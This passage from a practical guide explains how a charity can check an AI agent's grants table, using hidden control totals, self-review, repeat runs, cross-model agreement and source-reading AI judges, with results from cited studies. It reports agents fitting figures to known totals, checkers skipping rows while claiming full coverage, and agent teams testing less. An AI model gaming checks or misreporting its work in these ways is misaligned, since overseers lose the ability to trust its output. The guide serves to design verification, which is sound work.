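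The charity can also hold back some of the totals. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) keeps 30% to 60% of its tests hidden while an agent is being built. If the charity has control totals for 12 districts, it could give the agent six and keep six. If the first six match and the others don't, the agent may have adjusted its figures to fit or searched less carefully where it had no target. The charity reveals a hidden total when it gives it to the agent to correct a mismatch, so it should save some for later rounds.

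The agent still needs to know what the charity wants. *Relic* (2026) allows hidden test cases but not hidden requirements. The charity can conceal that a district's foundations gave £4.1 million, but it has to tell the agent that "given" means grants paid in each foundation's last financial year. Otherwise an honest agent could fail the check because it used a different definition.

Finally, the charity should test the checks, since Poeltl and colleagues found many that could hardly fail. It can make a copy of the table and introduce one error for each rule to catch, such as a deleted row, a repeated charity number or a total changed to text. If a rule doesn't flag its error, the charity should fix the rule before relying on it.

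## Can a second AI do the checking?

A program can confirm that £48,217 appears in a foundation's annual report, but checking whether that is the total the foundation gave last year requires reading the report. An AI model can do this reading for all 1,200 foundations. How many errors it finds depends largely on what it can see.

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | An error it can find | An error it tends to miss |
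|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its own work | Its table and the whole conversation | A total that doesn't match the rows | Its own misreading of the request |
| The same model repeats the job afresh | Only the original request | A misread digit | The same misreading of "last year" |
| A different model repeats the job | Only the original request | A mistake peculiar to one model | A mistake that both models make |
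| A model judges each value | The value and its source | A figure from the wrong column | A source about the wrong St John's Trust |

### Asking the agent to check itself

The easiest check is to tell the agent to go over its table again. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this kind of self-review on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model review them with different amounts of background.

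| What the reviewer had | Planted errors found | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The whole conversation and its first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| A new session with the request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| A new session with the work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% |

Each kind of review missed most of the errors. Most flags were not for planted errors, though some may have identified real faults. A second review in the same session did worse than one in a new session. Song first reported that a review in a new session also beats a single self-review, but withdrew this claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Without that run, the difference could be due to chance.

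*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) provides further evidence that models overlook their own mistakes. It uses "blind spot" for errors that a model leaves in its own output but corrects when they appear to come from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot rate was 41.4%.

Self-review can also damage a correct answer. Rosidi (2026), in *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, gave a model its own analyses of small tables and told it to verify everything. In one review, the model corrected a row count but approved a backwards conclusion. In another, it invented a correction that made a right answer wrong. This is an anecdote from a trade site, but it is a good reason to have the agent list its proposed changes instead of making them.

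### Running the job again

A repeat run is a better test if the model starts fresh from the original request. If it can see the first table, it may copy the values, and the match would then be no evidence that they are correct.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports a test in which seven models each extracted data from 18 papers on a heart-muscle protein five times. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. An average run got about 11% of the values wrong, so the values that were wrong every time made up about 40% of a typical run's errors. Running the same model again and comparing its answers can expose those errors only if the wrong answers differ between runs.

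A single run can also give a misleading estimate of a model's accuracy. Kimi K2.6 got 95.2% of the values right in one run and about 80% or less in each of the other four.

In another test, the models answered 23 yes-or-no questions about each of ten papers. Where two human reviewers agreed on the answer, the researchers compared it with the majority answer from five runs of the same model:

- When all five runs agreed, the answer matched the reviewers' 93.2% of the time.
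- When the runs split four to one, it matched 65.0% of the time.
- When they split three to two, it matched 55.2% of the time.

A split is therefore a strong reason to look at a cell. Agreement is weaker evidence that the cell is correct, especially on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. Even when at least 80% of its answers were the same, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. However, GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it had no source to read.

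### Using a different model

A different model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. The majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reviewers on 89.2% of the yes-or-no questions, while the majority answer from five different models matched them on 93.3%.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract 48 fields from each of eight knee surgery studies. Both models were fully right in 315 of the 384 fields (82%). The paper gives 95.1% as the share of fields where at least one was fully right, but the counts in its results table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. Neither model was fully right in the other 45 fields, so picking the better answer would still have left an incomplete or wrong value.

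GPT-5.2 was clearly wrong in 25 fields, and Gemini was also wrong in 15 of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only one or two fields. Eight studies are a small sample, though, and the models may sometimes have given different wrong answers. Comparing their answers would reveal those cases.

The two extractions cost $3.22 in total and took 27 and 36 minutes. At the same cost per document, a second extraction for 1,200 foundations would cost roughly $190 to $300, not counting the search for sources. A full review by a person would cost about £800 at the charity's rate of £15 an hour.

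### What shared errors do to a comparison

Suppose two extractors each get 5% of the charity's cells wrong, or 480 of 9,600. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the cells, or 24. Some of those 24 would still show up as disagreements, because the two wrong values would differ.

If the second extractor repeats two in five of the first one's errors identically, and their other errors fall in different cells, both give the same wrong value in 2% of the cells (192). Each extractor is also wrong alone in 3% of the cells, so they disagree in about 6% (576), and a person checks those cells.

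At 20 seconds a cell, checking the disagreements takes 3.2 hours and covers 288 of the first extractor's 480 errors. Checking 576 random cells would take the same time and cover about 29 errors. If the person corrects every error among the disagreements, the error rate falls from 5% to 2%.

| Share of errors that the other extractor repeats | Wrong and agreed | Disagreements | Time to check them |
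|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 cells | 768 cells | 4.3 hours |
| 40% | 192 cells | 576 cells | 3.2 hours |
| 60% | 288 cells | 384 cells | 2.1 hours |
| 80% | 384 cells | 192 cells | 1.1 hours |

Extractors disagree less when they share more errors. A charity that finds only 192 disagreements might conclude that its table is excellent, even though twice as many errors are hidden in the cells where the extractors agree.

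### How many errors do models share?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their error rates were about 8%, so when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

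The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail on the same items. Hossain and colleagues convert this into a number of independent judges with the formula used earlier for rows that share a source. For these three judges, it gives

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three votes from these models are therefore worth about 1.4 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

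Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of only 0.07), but the small models made many more mistakes. A vote among six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%).

These figures may overstate the problem for tables, because two judges choosing between only two options always agree when both are wrong, whereas two wrong grant totals can differ. Still, models often choose the same wrong answer even when they have more options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

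Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, correcting for chance. They also measured how much the models' ordinary writing differed, using a compression program that detects shared patterns in text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. This suggests choosing a second model whose writing differs from the first's, but the researchers haven't tested whether doing so makes a system more reliable.

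*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also make fewer errors overall, so using them can improve a table even as a second model becomes less useful for finding the errors that remain.

### A judge that opens the source

An AI judge that sees only the table can assess whether a deadline of 31 March is plausible, but invented deadlines are usually plausible too. If it can also open the foundation's website, it can look for the date there. Song's reviewers had no sources to consult, which may be one reason they found so few errors.

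bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, used a judge with access to the sources. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted records of plastic-recycling experiments from 561 papers. A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read the full paper alongside each record, checked every field, cited the relevant passages, and accepted the record or proposed corrections.

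People reviewed 112 records and agreed with the judge on 85.7%. The sample deliberately included every record on which the judge and a simpler text-matching program disagreed, so it was probably harder than average. The judge was significantly better than that program at catching values mixed up between similar experiments, an error similar to the charity's misattributed totals. The judge accepted 67.5% of all 3,942 records and rejected the other 1,280 or so.

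A judge can also be easier to get right than an extractor. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a judge given both the document and the extracted values produced more accurate values than the original extraction. The researchers attribute this to the judge having a candidate answer to check. A judge therefore needs to see the extracted value, but not the first agent's explanation, which might lead it to accept a mistake.

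Checking false alarms can take up much of the time saved. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model reviewed a table that people had compiled and suggested 38 additional excerpts for one part of it. Only eight seemed potentially useful, and four didn't come from the source. A second batch of reviews produced fewer but more relevant corrections.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags when most cells are correct. Suppose a judge finds 80% of the 480 errors in the charity's table and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,120 correct cells. It would flag 384 errors and 456 correct cells. Checking all 840 flagged cells would take about 4.7 hours, compared with 53 hours for a full review.

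AI judges also differ in strictness. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess 30 of the agent-written papers, it passed twice as many as the official judge did. An AI verifier in the same study recognised more of the correct numbers than a word-matching program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

For the charity, the judge should check the foundation's name, charity number and financial year before it checks the amount. If the agent cited the annual report of the wrong St John's Trust, every figure will match that report but belong to the wrong foundation. The judge should therefore do its own search for the charity number in the official register.

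### Letting disagreements decide what people review

Systematic reviews of medical research often have two people extract the same data separately and then resolve any disagreements. Researchers have tried replacing one or both people with AI. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with human reviewers 92.4% of the time, and 5.2% of its data were wrong. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that 94% of the values GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed on were correct.

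In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted the data first, GPT-4 compared their entries with the papers, and a person settled any disagreement. The charity could do this with a small list that a volunteer has compiled, but for 1,200 foundations it needs an agent to do the first extraction.

*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such a system. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted 22 fields from 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 45.6% of the items. Of those shared answers, 14.2% did not exactly match the experts' answers, and 4.7% were still wrong after allowing for differences in wording.

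How much agreement meant depended on the field. Before the study, the researchers had sorted the fields by how much interpretation they required.

| Kind of field | Exact matches when all four models agreed | Exact matches when three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 96.6% | 83.5% |
| Medium | 73.2% | 56.8% |
| Complex | 38.1% | 16.7% |

In the charity's table, agreement on a charity number is therefore much stronger evidence of accuracy than agreement on the causes a foundation supports. Romanov and colleagues found a similar difference. Models got the numerical constants right at least 99% of the time, but correctly identified the kind of protein preparation they belonged to only 80.7% of the time.

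Sanlier and colleagues estimate that accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those on which three models agreed and fully reviewing the rest would cut review work by 59%. They didn't time any reviewers, but assumed that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one. Accepting only unanimous answers in simple fields would automate just 26.3% of the items, but only 3.4% of those answers would fail to match exactly. They didn't measure how often the models invent values that aren't in the source, so the charity can't assume that a deadline is real because the models agree on it.

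Disagreements are also useful because one of the answers is often right, so the reviewer can check those answers against the source instead of searching from scratch. When all four models answered differently, the correct answer was among them 96.2% of the time, allowing for differences in wording.

Some disagreements come from an unclear question. In the study by Romanov and colleagues, two reviewers with PhD-level training disagreed on 20.9% of the yes-or-no assessments, and seven of the 23 questions accounted for two-thirds of those disagreements. If most of the charity's disagreements are in one column, the charity should clarify that column's definition before anyone checks individual cells.

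High agreement alone doesn't show that a table is accurate. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reports that two AI extractors agreed on 90.1% of 29,470 cells and describes this as consistency, not accuracy.

### When a team of agents checks less

Some products split a job among several agents, but this can reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), teams often checked less than a single agent did.

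In one task, a single agent or a team of agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, which was impossible with the data provided. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

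The programs written by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. Judging from the logs, responsibility seems to have been spread too thinly. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

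Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. A group chat partly helped two of the models, but it wasn't reliable either. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file.

The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, in a second task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The same combination worked best, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead also improved the results of teams running on Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

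Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their main tasks required choosing between conflicting goals rather than copying facts correctly. Still, a similar problem could arise if 12 agents each fill in 100 rows and none checks for foundations that appear in two batches. The charity can give every agent the same written definitions, make one agent responsible for the whole table, and let that agent correct any row.

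### Which uses does the evidence support?

The best argument for AI checking is that a small charity can afford to have every row checked. A volunteer who checks 100 rows leaves 1,100 unread, and may tire before finishing the 100. AI can also find mistakes that people have missed. When almost all the models' answers in the study by Romanov and colleagues differed from the human reference data, the researchers rechecked the data and found a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and magnesium values assigned to the wrong measurements.

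But an AI checker tends to miss the errors that are hardest for people to notice, such as a misunderstood definition or a real figure from the wrong report. Its approval can make matters worse, because a volunteer who hears that two models agree on 94% of the cells may stop looking for errors, although in the earlier example 192 of those cells are wrong. The checker may also skip rows and report that it checked them all, as agents often did in long file reviews.

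The evidence supports using a second AI to choose what a person should review, but not to certify that the table is right. For the charity, a different model could repeat the extraction without seeing the first table, and a judge could compare the most important values with their sources. A person would then review the values where the two tables disagree and those the judge flagged. Giving the checker one foundation at a time makes skipped rows easier to detect, because a program can check whether all 9,600 cells received a verdict.

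The charity can measure how well this works on its own table. It can plant errors in a copy, as it would for a volunteer, and count how many the AI flags and how many correct cells it flags by mistake. It should also have a person check a random sample of the cells where the models agree. In the example with 192 hidden errors, 150 such cells would take 50 minutes to check and would include at least one error about 96% of the time.
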